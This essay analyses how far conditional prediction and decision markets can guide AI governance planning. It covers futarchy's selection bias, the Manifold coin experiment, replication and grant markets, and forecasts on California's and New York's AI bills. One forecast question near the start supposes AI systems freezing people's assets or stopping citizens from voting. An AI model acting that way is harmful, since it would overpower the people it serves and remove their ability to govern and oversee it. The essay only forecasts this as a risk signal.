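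Two groups rated a shortlist of the questions. Eight superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and 11 experts put it at 16.8%. Each expert saw only a random part of the list, so no question had more than six expert ratings.

Among the events that could happen by 2030, both groups found an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" the most informative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, AI systems would have to do something like freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The five experts who rated this question gave the event a 37% chance on average, and thought it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely as they currently estimate. For the expert group as a whole, that means a rise from about 17% to about 32%.

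A reader of the summary was surprised that the experts apparently thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. The reader accepted that a warning shot would be a sign of dangerous AI. But it could also frighten governments and companies into taking the risk seriously, and it wasn't obvious why the first effect should be so much larger.

The researchers replied that with four to six experts per question, nobody should read much into one number. They also suggested that this type of warning shot might not prompt a useful response, or might be especially hard to recover from. They cited the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for events that would change their beliefs. That study's "concerned" group overlapped substantially with the experts. Warning shots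 that killed many people or did a lot of damage would have lowered the group's estimate of the risk, mostly because of the response the reader had in mind. Two questions about "warning shots" can therefore get opposite answers, so a planner has to check the exact trigger in each question.

The experts could reasonably have given the same answer even if they believed that warning shots make the world safer. In the worked example, the study's measure would show that a catastrophe is 1.4 times as likely if the law passes as it is overall, even though the law prevents a quarter of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

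The superforecasters' answers to another question in the study show this more clearly. On average, they lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction by about a fifth when asked to assume that by 2070 no AI system would be both highly capable and "aligned", meaning that it did well on safety tests and experts trusted it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the respondents took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all. It would be wrong to conclude from the lower estimate that aligning AI is dangerous.

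The sizes of these changes are not reliable. On average, the superforecasters thought the administrative warning shot would make extinction 13 times as likely, but nearly all of that increase came from one person. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven expected almost no change on average.

The study aimed to find events worth watching, and conditional probabilities are the right tool for that. The researchers measured how much each respondent could expect to learn from the answer to a question. By that measure, their questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. An event can be worth watching even if causing or preventing it would not change the outcome being forecast.

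### The 59-cent coin that sold for 90 cents

In a decision market, someone chooses between options by comparing the prices of conditional markets, one for each option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing this way, which he called futarchy. The blogger Dynomight has argued since 2022 that futarchy can't work as intended, because refunding the bets on the rejected options distorts what traders will pay.

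In 2025, Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market on Manifold. Hanson quotes the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Each coin has its own market, and 24 hours before the markets close, everyone learns which side coin B lands on. Bailey then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Shares in that coin pay 1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other coin get a refund.

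Coin A has the better chance of heads, but traders quickly bid coin B up to about 90%. They were right to. Suppose a trader pays m for a share in coin B. If it is the always-heads coin, its price will rise after the announcement, Bailey will flip it, and she will collect 1. If it is the always-tails coin, other traders will probably sell it, Bailey will flip coin A instead, and she will get her m back. Write q for the chance of a refund if coin B proves bad. Her share is worth

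0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × q × m,

and she breaks even when this equals m, which gives

m = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

| Chance of a refund if coin B is bad (q) | Break-even price of coin B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 84% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A price of 0.90 therefore fits a trader who thinks she has an 84% chance of a refund if coin B is bad. She might worry that too few people would sell after the announcement, or she might want some profit. The formula also gives the probability that coin B lands heads *given that Bailey flips it*, so the price is a correct conditional probability. But it is 31 points above the chance of heads if Bailey flipped the coin today.

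The experiment did not lead to a bad choice. By the time the market closed, everyone knew what coin B was, and Dynomight agreed that the final prices were right. Flipping coin B if it is good and coin A otherwise gives heads about 84% of the time, much better than committing to coin A at the start. But people who looked at the market early and took 90% as coin B's chance of heads could have been misled.

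Dynomight then described a version in which the choice can also go wrong. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the markets resolve at once and a 1-in-30 chance that everyone learns what coin B is. The two events are equally likely to come first, so q is 50% and coin B should trade at 0.74. Half the time, the markets will resolve before anyone learns what coin B is, and the higher price will select the worse coin. That makes little difference when the chances of heads are 59% and 60%. But by the same arithmetic, coin B would trade above coin A even if its chance of heads were only 43%.

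### Where Hanson and his critics disagree

Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices, and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. He calls the problem decision selection bias. It arises when the decision-maker acts on information that appears after traders set the price. He says he first discussed it in 1999, and his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. The dispute is about how common the problem is and whether a well-run decision market can avoid it.

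Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* uses the example of a company deciding whether to dump its chief executive. Speculators know only roughly what the company would be worth with and without him, but the people deciding know both values exactly and pick the higher one. Each conditional price therefore covers only the cases in which that choice was better, so both prices are too high. The speculators' best information suggests the company would be worth more without him, but the conditional price is higher if he stays.

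He designed this as a worst case, and shows a range of similar examples in which the bias seldom reverses the advice. Those examples are less reassuring for AI policy, because his decision-makers pick whichever option leads to the better result, while legislators often act because things are already going badly. In the worked example, the law would still look harmful even if it halved the risk.

Some later critics argue that giving the market control doesn't solve the problem, because traders' own information can cause the bias. Suppose a market decides whether to impose emergency limits on AI, and traders expect approval only if some traders privately know of a serious danger. Approval would then be evidence of danger, so the price of "disaster, given approval" would be high, and the market might reject limits that would have helped.

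Defenders reply that if the decision depends only on the final prices, it reveals nothing that the prices didn't already contain. This is a good answer for the last trade before the decision, if the prices already reflect what traders know, but a weak one for earlier trades, because other people's information can still arrive, as it did in the coin experiment. Hanson and his critics disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, since Dynomight mostly criticizes prices in general and Hanson mostly defends prices at the moment of choice.

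### Deciding by price and merely watching it

Several objections to futarchy apply only if the price affects the decision. For example, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

Suppose a government promises to adopt whichever of two AI policies has the higher price for "no serious incident". A trader knows that policy A would succeed 80% of the time and policy B 70%. Policy A trades at 78%, so she can earn little by correcting its price, but policy B trades at 40%. She sells policy A until its price falls to 65% and buys policy B until its price rises to 69%. The government adopts policy B, the market refunds her bets on policy A, and she owns shares worth 70% that she bought for much less. Another informed trader could stop her by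 buying policy A, but few markets on AI governance have two informed traders.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a related risk for organizations that use the price of their own asset to decide which proposals to adopt. A proposer can make the asset trade higher if the proposal passes, even when the proposal doesn't create matching value for the asset's holders. The suggested defenses need human reviewers, so the system can't run on prices alone.

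A planner who watches a Manifold market on Congress can mostly ignore these objections, because Congress won't pass a law because of the market's price. But correlation is still a problem for anyone who reads the gap between two conditional prices as the effect of a policy, even if no decision-maker has seen the market.

The problem in the coin experiment also affects her, although no real trigger works like Bailey's rule. Imagine a market on whether an AI company's next model will cause a serious incident, with refunds if the company doesn't release it. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model, if released, causes an incident 30% of the time, and a safe one 1% of the time. The company tests the model first, and the tests stop 90% of dangerous models and no safe ones. An accurate price would then be 1.7%. If the company released the model without testing it,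 the chance of an incident would be 6.8%, so the 1.7% price isn't a reason to skip the tests.

### Random decisions

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random, because a coin flip can't depend on how dangerous AI is. If a coin flip decided whether the law in the worked example took effect, accurate prices would be 8.25% with it and 11% without it, and the gap would be the law's true effect. Work by Yiling Chen, which *Carroll Mechanisms* also cites, builds randomness into the decision rule.

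Randomizing every law would be absurd, so Hanson suggests doing it rarely. In one version, decision-makers roll two dice, and if both land on one, they flip a coin to choose between two policies. They would look only at markets conditional on that roll. But two ones come up once in 36 rolls, so each of the two conditional markets would have about a 1.4% chance of being triggered, which is too low for traders to bother correcting most errors.

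*Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less demanding approach for futarchy, randomly rejecting 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A commenter asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. The worked example suggests that it would. If someone randomly blocked 5% of the laws, the ordinary "no law" price would rise only from 7.5% to 7.8%, because worlds with a blocked law would be a tiny share of all worlds without the law. A market conditional on a random block would give a price of 17.4%. Comparing that with the 13.1% price for worlds with the law gives the right answer, a cut of one quarter. But a random block would happen in fewer than 2% of worlds, so this condition would also be very unlikely to be met.

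Critics add that rare randomization makes manipulation cheap if decision-makers follow the price the rest of the time. Suppose 1% of decisions are random, half of those adopt the proposal, and bets count only when the decision is random. A company that bets up the price of its own proposal then risks losing that money only 0.5% of the time, and may get the proposal adopted in most other cases.

Legislatures are unlikely to pass or reject AI laws at random, but an agency might randomize a smaller decision, such as which companies it inspects first. Planners could then trust the gap between two conditional prices much more as an estimate of the decision's effect, though within a year or two they could also compare the actual results.

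### Insiders and late prices

Hanson's other remedies are meant to prevent new information from arriving between the price and the decision. One is to let the decision-makers, or others with the same information, trade in the market. This could help when an AI company is deciding whether to pause, but not much when the question is how Congress would respond to a disaster that hasn't happened. Officials who bet on their own decisions would also risk the kind of insider-trading cases already seen on real-money exchanges.

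Another is to announce when the decision will be made and use only the prices from just before it. In the worked example, suppose everyone knows by the day before the vote whether the danger is severe. If it is severe, the prices would be 15% with the law and 20% without it. If it is mild, they would be 1.5% and 2%. In both cases, the prices imply that the law cuts the risk by a quarter. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options. That could work for a company board, but a planner preparing years ahead can't use prices that won't exist until just before the decision.

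Astral Codex Ten proposes avoiding this delay by opening a second set of markets, in which traders predict the conditional prices on the day before the decision. Its example is an election in which an oil discovery would help both the economy and the Republicans. The Democrats would add three percentage points more to GDP than the Republicans, with or without oil, but ordinary conditional markets would show a gap of only 1.4 points. Markets on the later prices would show the full three. For the AI law, such markets would also be correct, at 8.25% and 11%.

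According to the blog, the method fails if the decision depends on something traders still don't know on the last day. It also needs accurate late prices for both options, which may be hard to get. If everyone expects the law to pass the day before the vote, the condition for the market on what happens without it is very unlikely to be met.

The low-stakes markets on AI governance that planners can look up today use none of these remedies. A planner can use their prices to prepare for a trigger she doesn't control. If she is deciding whether to cause the trigger, she first needs to work out what else would probably be true in the worlds where it happens, and she can't learn that from the price alone.

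## How conditional markets did when they could be checked

The reasons given so far for distrusting conditional prices are based mostly on what traders would gain by correcting them. A more direct test is to compare many of these prices with actual outcomes, which is possible only for markets whose triggers occurred.

### How many markets a check needs

Suppose 1,000 conditional markets all stand at 30%, and each has a trigger with a 5% chance of happening. About 50 triggers will happen, giving about 50 results to check the prices against. If 30% is right, the outcome should follow about 15 times, but by chance alone the count could easily be anywhere from 9 to 21. Fifty results can estimate the true frequency only to within about 13 points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/50)), so the check would often miss an error of ten points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 320 results, and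 therefore about 6,500 markets.

Markets on AI governance would be harder to check than this because many of them share a trigger. If the 50 results came from five AI incidents with ten markets on each, one government's strong reaction to an incident could settle all ten markets on it the same way. In the worst case, the 50 results would provide only as much evidence as five independent results, and the margin of error would be about 40 points.

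The markets that produce results also differ from the ones that don't. Suppose 900 markets each have a 2% chance of being triggered, and their prices are wrong by 20 points on average because nobody corrects them. Another 100 each have a 50% chance of being triggered and are wrong by 3 points on average. About 18 of the first group and 50 of the second will produce a result. The average error among those 68 will be 7.5 points, compared with 18 points across all 1,000.

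A different distortion, which economists call the winner's curse, arises when an organization uses the prices to choose projects. Suppose ten projects would each grow by $20 million if funded, but traders wrongly forecast $10 million for five of them and $30 million for the other five. The average forecast is right, but if the organization funds the five with the highest forecasts, it can check only those, and each will be $10 million too high.

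### Markets on whether a study will replicate

The biggest test so far comes from social science. In 2019, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched a program called SCORE to estimate how likely the findings of about 3,000 papers were to replicate, meaning to hold up when other researchers tested them on new data. The trigger was that somebody tested the finding, and the outcome was that it held up. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the plans of one forecasting team, which expected about 250 tests. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* states that researchers would test about 5% of the claims.

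*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* used 37 replications to score the forecasts, little more than 1% of the papers. The team's markets and surveys were on the right side of 50% for about 73% of them, give or take about 14 points. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of the 164 papers that researchers tested across the whole program held up, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The forecasts also ranked findings fairly well, placing one that held up above one that didn't about 76% of the time.

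*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four earlier projects in which traders bet on findings that researchers were definitely going to test. The prices were also right for about 73% of the 103 findings. Testing only a small share of the claims did not visibly reduce accuracy, though a modest loss could easily go undetected with only 37 results.

One reason may be that the organizers paid more for bets that were unlikely to count. For *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 researchers $50 each to bet on 41 published experiments. They announced that they would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Each study in the middle group had a 2-in-17 chance of being repeated, so a correct share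 in either of the two drawn paid 8.5 tokens instead of one.

If a bet counts with probability q, the finding holds up with probability p and a share costs m, then a share that pays 1/q is worth q × p × 1/q = p on average. The expected profit is p − m, compared with q × (p − m) in a market with refunds, so an unlikely trigger no longer weakens the incentive to trade. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that without the random draws, traders would have had reason to bet only on the studies most likely to be chosen.

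This is hard to copy for an AI disaster, because the organizer needs to know q to set the multiplier. If she pays 20 tokens a share because she thinks the trigger is 5% likely, but it is really 2% likely, a share is worth only 0.4 × p.

The results were good:

| Studies | Average price | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |

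The close match between prices and results is partly luck. Ten successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate from 52% to 98%, and four out of 12 with a rate from 10% to 65%. The prices had a Brier score of 0.188, better than the 0.25 from forecasting the overall rate of 54% every time. The choice of studies improved that score, because prices near 50% score badly even when they are right, and only two of the 17 studies priced in that middle range were included. Trading added little to what the researchers already believed. In a survey taken before the market opened, their average forecasts scored 0.202 and had a correlation of 0.90 with the final prices.

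Another set of markets within SCORE did less well. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 100 claims from papers posted early in the pandemic, before peer review. Replications produced usable results for 29 of them. The organizers set each opening price with a formula based on the p-value, a measure of how surprising the original data would be if there were no real effect. The opening prices were on the right side of 50% for 22 of the 29 claims (76%), and the final prices for 20 (69%). Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right for 19 (66%).

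### Why replications are a favorable case

A commenter on *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) worried that the results would depend heavily on which studies the organizers tested. The project addressed this by having an independent team choose about 200 of them at random. Random choice also removes the gap between correlation and effect, so traders can ignore whether a study is chosen and just estimate the chance that its finding will hold up.

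The claims to be tested weren't always chosen at random. In the COVID-19 project, research teams volunteered for claims that suited their expertise and free time. But a team's free time has little to do with whether a claim is true, so the selection was still much closer to random than an AI disaster would be. A trader estimating whether a law would pass after an AI disaster has to consider how the disaster would change public opinion, the companies involved and perhaps the government.

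Traders in replication markets also had plenty of evidence. They could read the original paper, check its sample size, and look up how often similar findings had held up in earlier projects. Traders with less evidence did much worse. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary markets, with no trigger, on 22 hypotheses that researchers were about to test with new experimental designs. Only 39 people traded, and neither the markets nor a survey predicted the results well. Marcoci and colleagues report that both were right half the time. A law passed after an unprecedented AI disaster is more like those new experiments than like a replication.

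### Optimism's grant contest

In 2025, Optimism, an organization that runs a group of blockchains, used a decision market to award some of its grants. Forecasters predicted how much users' deposits with each of 22 projects would grow over 84 days if the project received 100,000 units of Optimism's cryptocurrency. The five projects with the highest forecasts would receive the grants. Forecasters bet with play money, but the most accurate could win rewards. A grants council separately ranked the same 22 projects.

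Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 4,122 of the 4,552 accounts that signed up were suspected bots. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, or about 270 per project, so a lack of trading did not distort the prices.

Deposits with the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits with the council's original top five. The two lists shared two projects, and most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also came close to picking a different five, since its forecasts for the fifth and sixth projects were both about $41.2 million and differed by only about $36,000.

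According to Optimism, the market's five picks included the two projects that grew most, which a random draw of five from the 22 would do only about 4% of the time. The market also picked the worst performer on either list. One person who ranked projects for the council said it was a poor benchmark because it had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, and suggested comparing the market with a random draw instead. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

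The forecasts themselves were far too high. Traders expected the five winners to grow by $239 million in total, and by the same commenter's count they grew by about $31 million. Optimism offers several explanations:

- Forecasters lost nothing by being wrong.
- Projects and their supporters could push up a forecast to win a grant.
- The 50 million play tokens that Optimism supplied to start trading may have served as an anchor for the forecasts.

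Free tokens explain why traders might be careless, but not why nearly all of them would err upwards. The grants explain that better, because a supporter could spend free tokens to help a project win real money. The anchor also fits the numbers well. The projects ranked third to tenth all had forecasts between $37 million and $47 million, just below $50 million, even though their own estimates were much lower.

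The winner's curse accounts for only part of the error. Even if the market had forecast that each of the five winners would grow only as much as the tenth-ranked project, the total forecast would have been $187 million, six times the actual growth. Another $59 million of the error came from Rocket Pool, the market's first choice, whose deposits stayed at zero. Some forecasters apparently thought Rocket Pool's tokens would count wherever people deposited them, but the rules counted only deposits with Rocket Pool itself. Even without Rocket Pool, the forecasts were nearly six times too high.

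The contest also shows how hard it is to separate a forecast of growth from an estimate of a grant's effect. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared the projects just above and below the market's cutoff. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. Traders may have picked projects that were already growing, which is a sensible way to forecast growth but doesn't identify where a grant would help most.

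### Follow-ups with real money

Optimism suggested that real stakes would make the forecasts more accurate. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, had already announced in *Futarchy Meets Governance* a parallel experiment in which forecasters would deposit a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The foundation also changed the wording of the question after seeing what went wrong at Optimism.

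The Uniswap Foundation's first market ran for five days in July 2025 and chose which of four lending projects would get $100,000, according to *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*. Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports that forecasters traded $70,000 and that the winner, Morpho, averaged $207 million in deposits over 30 days. Walsh doesn't say what traders had forecast, so the result can't show whether using real money stopped the exaggeration. The update also doesn't report the outcome of a second market planned for August. The foundation committed another $250,000 to a separate campaign to attract lending through Morpho, so it is difficult to credit the growth to the market's choice. And because the $100,000 grant was larger than the total amount traded, a project could have had good reason to spend money raising its own price.

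A 2026 experiment did publish its forecasts. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) describes real-money markets on 16 films, in which 113 people predicted how Kleros' chief technology officer would score each film if he watched it. A score of 70 meant he liked the film more than 70% of the films he had rated. Many traders used $25 or $50 of free credit. He watched the three films with the highest market prices, one drawn at random, and one he chose himself.

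| Film | Why he watched it | Market | His score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | High price | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | High price | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | High price | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market was off by 32 points on average. Kleros considers this encouraging, because the average ratings on a film site were off by 38 points and ChatGPT, which had only public information about his tastes, was off by about 42. But a guess of 50 for every film would have been off by only 22.

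The market's ranking of the five films was no better. It was off by an average of 2.4 places per film, the largest average error possible. A random order would be off by 1.6 places on average.

The winner's curse probably contributed here too. The three films he watched because of their high prices were overrated by more than 40 points on average, and the randomly drawn one by 17. Kleros adds that he tends to remember and rate films he liked, so a film had to be better than many of those to get a high percentile. The sample is tiny, with five films rated by one man who had already seen the prices. Still, the markets made large errors despite using real money and having more than a hundred traders.

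### Conditional forecasts without a published record

Metaculus' Conditional Cup was a tournament for conditional forecasts made without money. Metaculus planned to add one question a week for 14 months and then name a "first champion of conditional forecasting", but no scores appear to have been published. Even with scores, if each of 60 conditional pairs had a trigger with a 5% chance of happening, only about three would have tested forecasts of what happens *after* the trigger, and the other 57 would have tested forecasts of what happens without it.

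Manifold markets also helped choose AI safety research projects for the MARS program in 2025. Their subject is closer to AI governance than films or blockchain deposits are, and their traders probably resemble the people who bet on AI laws. But it is unclear whether anyone has published a comparison of the prices with what the chosen projects achieved, so these markets aren't yet evidence for or against the reliability of conditional markets.

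### Ranking options and getting the numbers right

The table sorts the cases by how often the trigger happened, what traders had at stake and whether the prices drove the decision.

| Case | Chance of the trigger | Stakes | Did prices decide? | Ranking | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE papers | About 5% | Small rewards | No | Fairly good | Right side of 50% for 73% |
| Optimism grants | 23% | Play money and prizes | Yes | Mixed | Nearly eight times too high |
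| Uniswap grant | 25% | Real money | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Film scores | 31% | Real money, some of it free credit | For three of five | As bad as possible | Off by 32 points |
| COVID-19 claims | 35% | Small rewards | No | Weak | Right side of 50% for 69% |
| 41 online experiments | 63% | $50 each, provided by the organizers | For 24 of 26 | Good | Close |

(The chance of the trigger is the share of options that the organizers funded, watched or tested. For the SCORE papers it is the planned share.)

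The markets on the SCORE papers and the 41 experiments did best, and their traders were mostly judging familiar kinds of evidence in a field they knew. Performance didn't consistently rise or fall with the chance of the trigger or the size of the stakes. The table has too few cases, with too many differences between them, to show how much each feature matters.

Prices can rank options well even when they are far off, if the same error affects every option. An anchor that adds $30 million to every forecast leaves the order unchanged. In the coin experiment, an extreme example, a price 31 points too high still led to a good choice. But ranking can fail when the errors differ between options, as they did when traders overrated three critically acclaimed films and underrated an action movie.

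Errors shared by two conditional prices can cancel out when a planner compares them, but she gets no such benefit from a single price on an AI law. If traders give a licensing law a 40% chance and a treaty a 20% chance after the same AI incident, she can trust the order somewhat more than either number, provided that people have traded both markets recently. She can't assume that the order is as reliable as it was for the SCORE papers. The triggers in those markets were about as unlikely as an AI disaster might be, but the organizers raised the payouts to compensate, and the choice of papers to test had little to do with whether the findings were true.

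## The record and the wording of AI governance forecasts

None of these tests involved AI policy. Forecasts about AI policy are harder to grade because governments have made few decisions that markets covered in advance, and because the result often depends on how someone interprets the question.

### The AI Pathways workshop

An early set of conditional forecasts on AI policy came from a panel rather than a market. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts for two days. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answer to each question and cautions that the numbers are not very robust. Only five or six people answered a typical question. The median of five answers is the third-highest, so one different participant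 could have changed it a lot.

Events have since settled some of the questions, at least roughly:

| Forecast | Median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| The US limits the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025 | 30% after a moderate AI catastrophe, 10% otherwise | No |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in May 2024 |
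| Both major candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| Open-source developers match GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 |

The panel's biggest miss was its 15% forecast for a reporting requirement by 2026. Five months after Aldred's report, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. He used an existing emergency-powers law and didn't need Congress, a route that participants who were picturing a new statute may have overlooked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Aldred's summary is unclear on whether "by 2026" means at any time before 2026 or in force when 2026 began. The order meets the first definition but not the second, under which 15% looks like a good forecast.

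The forecast on computing power is the closest to a conditional price on AI policy and the hardest to grade. The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that leads a senior official of one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to publicly express concern. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage. On a loose reading of "disaster", the trigger may well have happened before 2025, and the 30% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09. On a strict reading, it didn't happen, and only the 10% forecast counts, with a score of 0.01. Both scores look good, but one negative outcome isn't enough to tell whether the 20-point gap between the forecasts was right.

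The gap also isn't the effect of a disaster alone, because the trigger includes an official's statement.

The panel's forecasts are hard to reconcile. Participants gave limits on computing power a 15% chance by 2027, so the chance by 2025 can't have been higher than 15%. The conditional forecasts were 30% with a moderate catastrophe before 2025 and 10% without one, which means the catastrophe can't have been more than 25% likely (10% + 0.25 × 20 points = 15%). Even at 25%, there would be no chance of new limits in 2025 or 2026, which the participants probably didn't believe. Different small groups answered different questions, so their medians needn't be consistent.

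The 50% forecast on a joint commitment depends on what "constrain" means. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That is a joint commitment to constrain development, but a strict judge could object that it constrains nobody until a company reaches a threshold.

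### Prices before three decisions

Three state bills allow market prices to be compared with results. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. As first written, the bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*). A year later he signed SB 53, a transparency bill (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports, became law in December 2025.

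| Market (all on Manifold) | Date of the price | Chance of a law | Traders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | September 20, 2024 | 23% | 35 | Veto on September 29 |
| Any California AI safety bill in 2025 | September 13, 2025, or earlier | 52% | 13 | Law on September 29 |
| RAISE Act, three answers | December 6, 2025 | 70% | 26 | Law on December 19 |
| RAISE Act, three answers | Between December 11 and 16, 2025 | 43% | 32 | Law on December 19 |
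| RAISE Act, yes or no | December 15, 2025 | 49% | 19 | Law on December 19 |

Three decisions are too few to judge calibration. The 52% is also a weak forecast. It comes from Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, where 13 people had traded about M1,300 in total, and it is close to the 50% at which most Manifold markets open. The market later resolved YES, by which time it had 17 traders.

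In Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, traders put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and Newsom letting the bill become law unsigned at 6%. Traders in two other Manifold markets put the chance of the bill becoming law at 26% and 23%. When the chance of a veto was still near 50%, someone asked in *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* why it was so high, since California's governor vetoes only about 15% of bills. One person replied that the chance was 80%, because Nancy Pelosi and the big technology companies opposed this bill and Newsom was thought to have national ambitions. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the traders who departed from the base rate were right.

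Another trader, who thought a veto about 60% likely, said his position was largely an "emotional hedge". He wanted the bill to pass and would at least win some mana if it didn't. Hedging like this pushes prices in the opposite direction from the wishful betting found in markets on people's own goals, so a planner can't assume that supporters of AI regulation will always make its passage look too likely.

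People could also bet real money on SB 1047. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* records 519 traders and $554,000 in trades on Polymarket. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, a cash-prize version of one of its markets, drew 103 traders. The RAISE Act had only play-money markets. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* reports that a search of Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt in December 2025 found no market on it.

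### When is a rewritten bill the same bill?

Both markets on the RAISE Act stood at 80% on December 8. That week, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the bill to follow SB 53 more closely (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025), and both prices fell below 50%. The bill became law on December 19.

The rewrite raised the question of whether the bill would still count as the RAISE Act in the three-answer market, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*. A weakened version would count, but a "fundamentally different" bill would not. On December 11 the market's creator announced that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would be considered fundamentally different.

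This ruling explains only part of the drop, most of which must have come from doubt about whether Governor Hochul would sign anything. The other market, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, required only that she sign the act by the end of the year, and it still fell to 49%. If the 43% and the 49% had come from the same moment, they would imply that traders saw about a 12% chance that the creator would disqualify a bill she had signed (1 − 43/49).

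Traders may not have read the ruling carefully. An automatic summary on the page put a copy of SB 53 under "Not approved by the legislature", although legislators had passed the bill in June. Manifold traders gave a 0.9% probability to that answer and 57% to the answer that legislators had approved the bill but it had not become law.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the bill on December 19. The market's creator had been betting against the bill, so they sold M18,235 of NO shares to remove the conflict of interest and asked other traders for arguments. The final text came out in January. The creator gave the old text, the new text and the market's terms to two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT, and planned to poll colleagues if the models disagreed. Both models answered that the act had become law, and the market paid out on that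 basis, after traders had bet M140,000.

That was probably the right decision, but a planner could not have learned from either price how strict the law would be. The version that legislators passed had fines of up to $30 million. The law that takes effect in January 2027 caps fines for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, written to save the stronger version, quotes the 80% price but says the chance of a major rewrite was unknown.

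For a while, the price in the yes/no market also didn't reflect any knowledge of the bill. A trader who knew no details about it explained in the comments on Manifold that they had been lowering prices in inactive markets as the year ran out. Another trader, who knew that Hochul was likely to decide around Christmas, then bought M2,000 of YES in response. Lowering prices as a deadline approaches makes sense for events that could happen on any day, but not for a decision by a governor who usually leaves controversial bills until December.

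Forecasts were no steadier when forecasters had nothing at stake. On Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), the crowd's forecast once rose 28 percentage points in a day, to 59%.

### Policy markets on the big exchanges

The lack of a real-money RAISE market is typical. Dan Schwarz, in a 2026 analysis for Asterisk, counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $1.42 billion in trades. Nearly half of that trading was on three subjects: a US government shutdown ($288 million), whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to lead the Federal Reserve ($238 million) and a ban on TikTok ($145 million). The median policy market had about $30,000 in trades.

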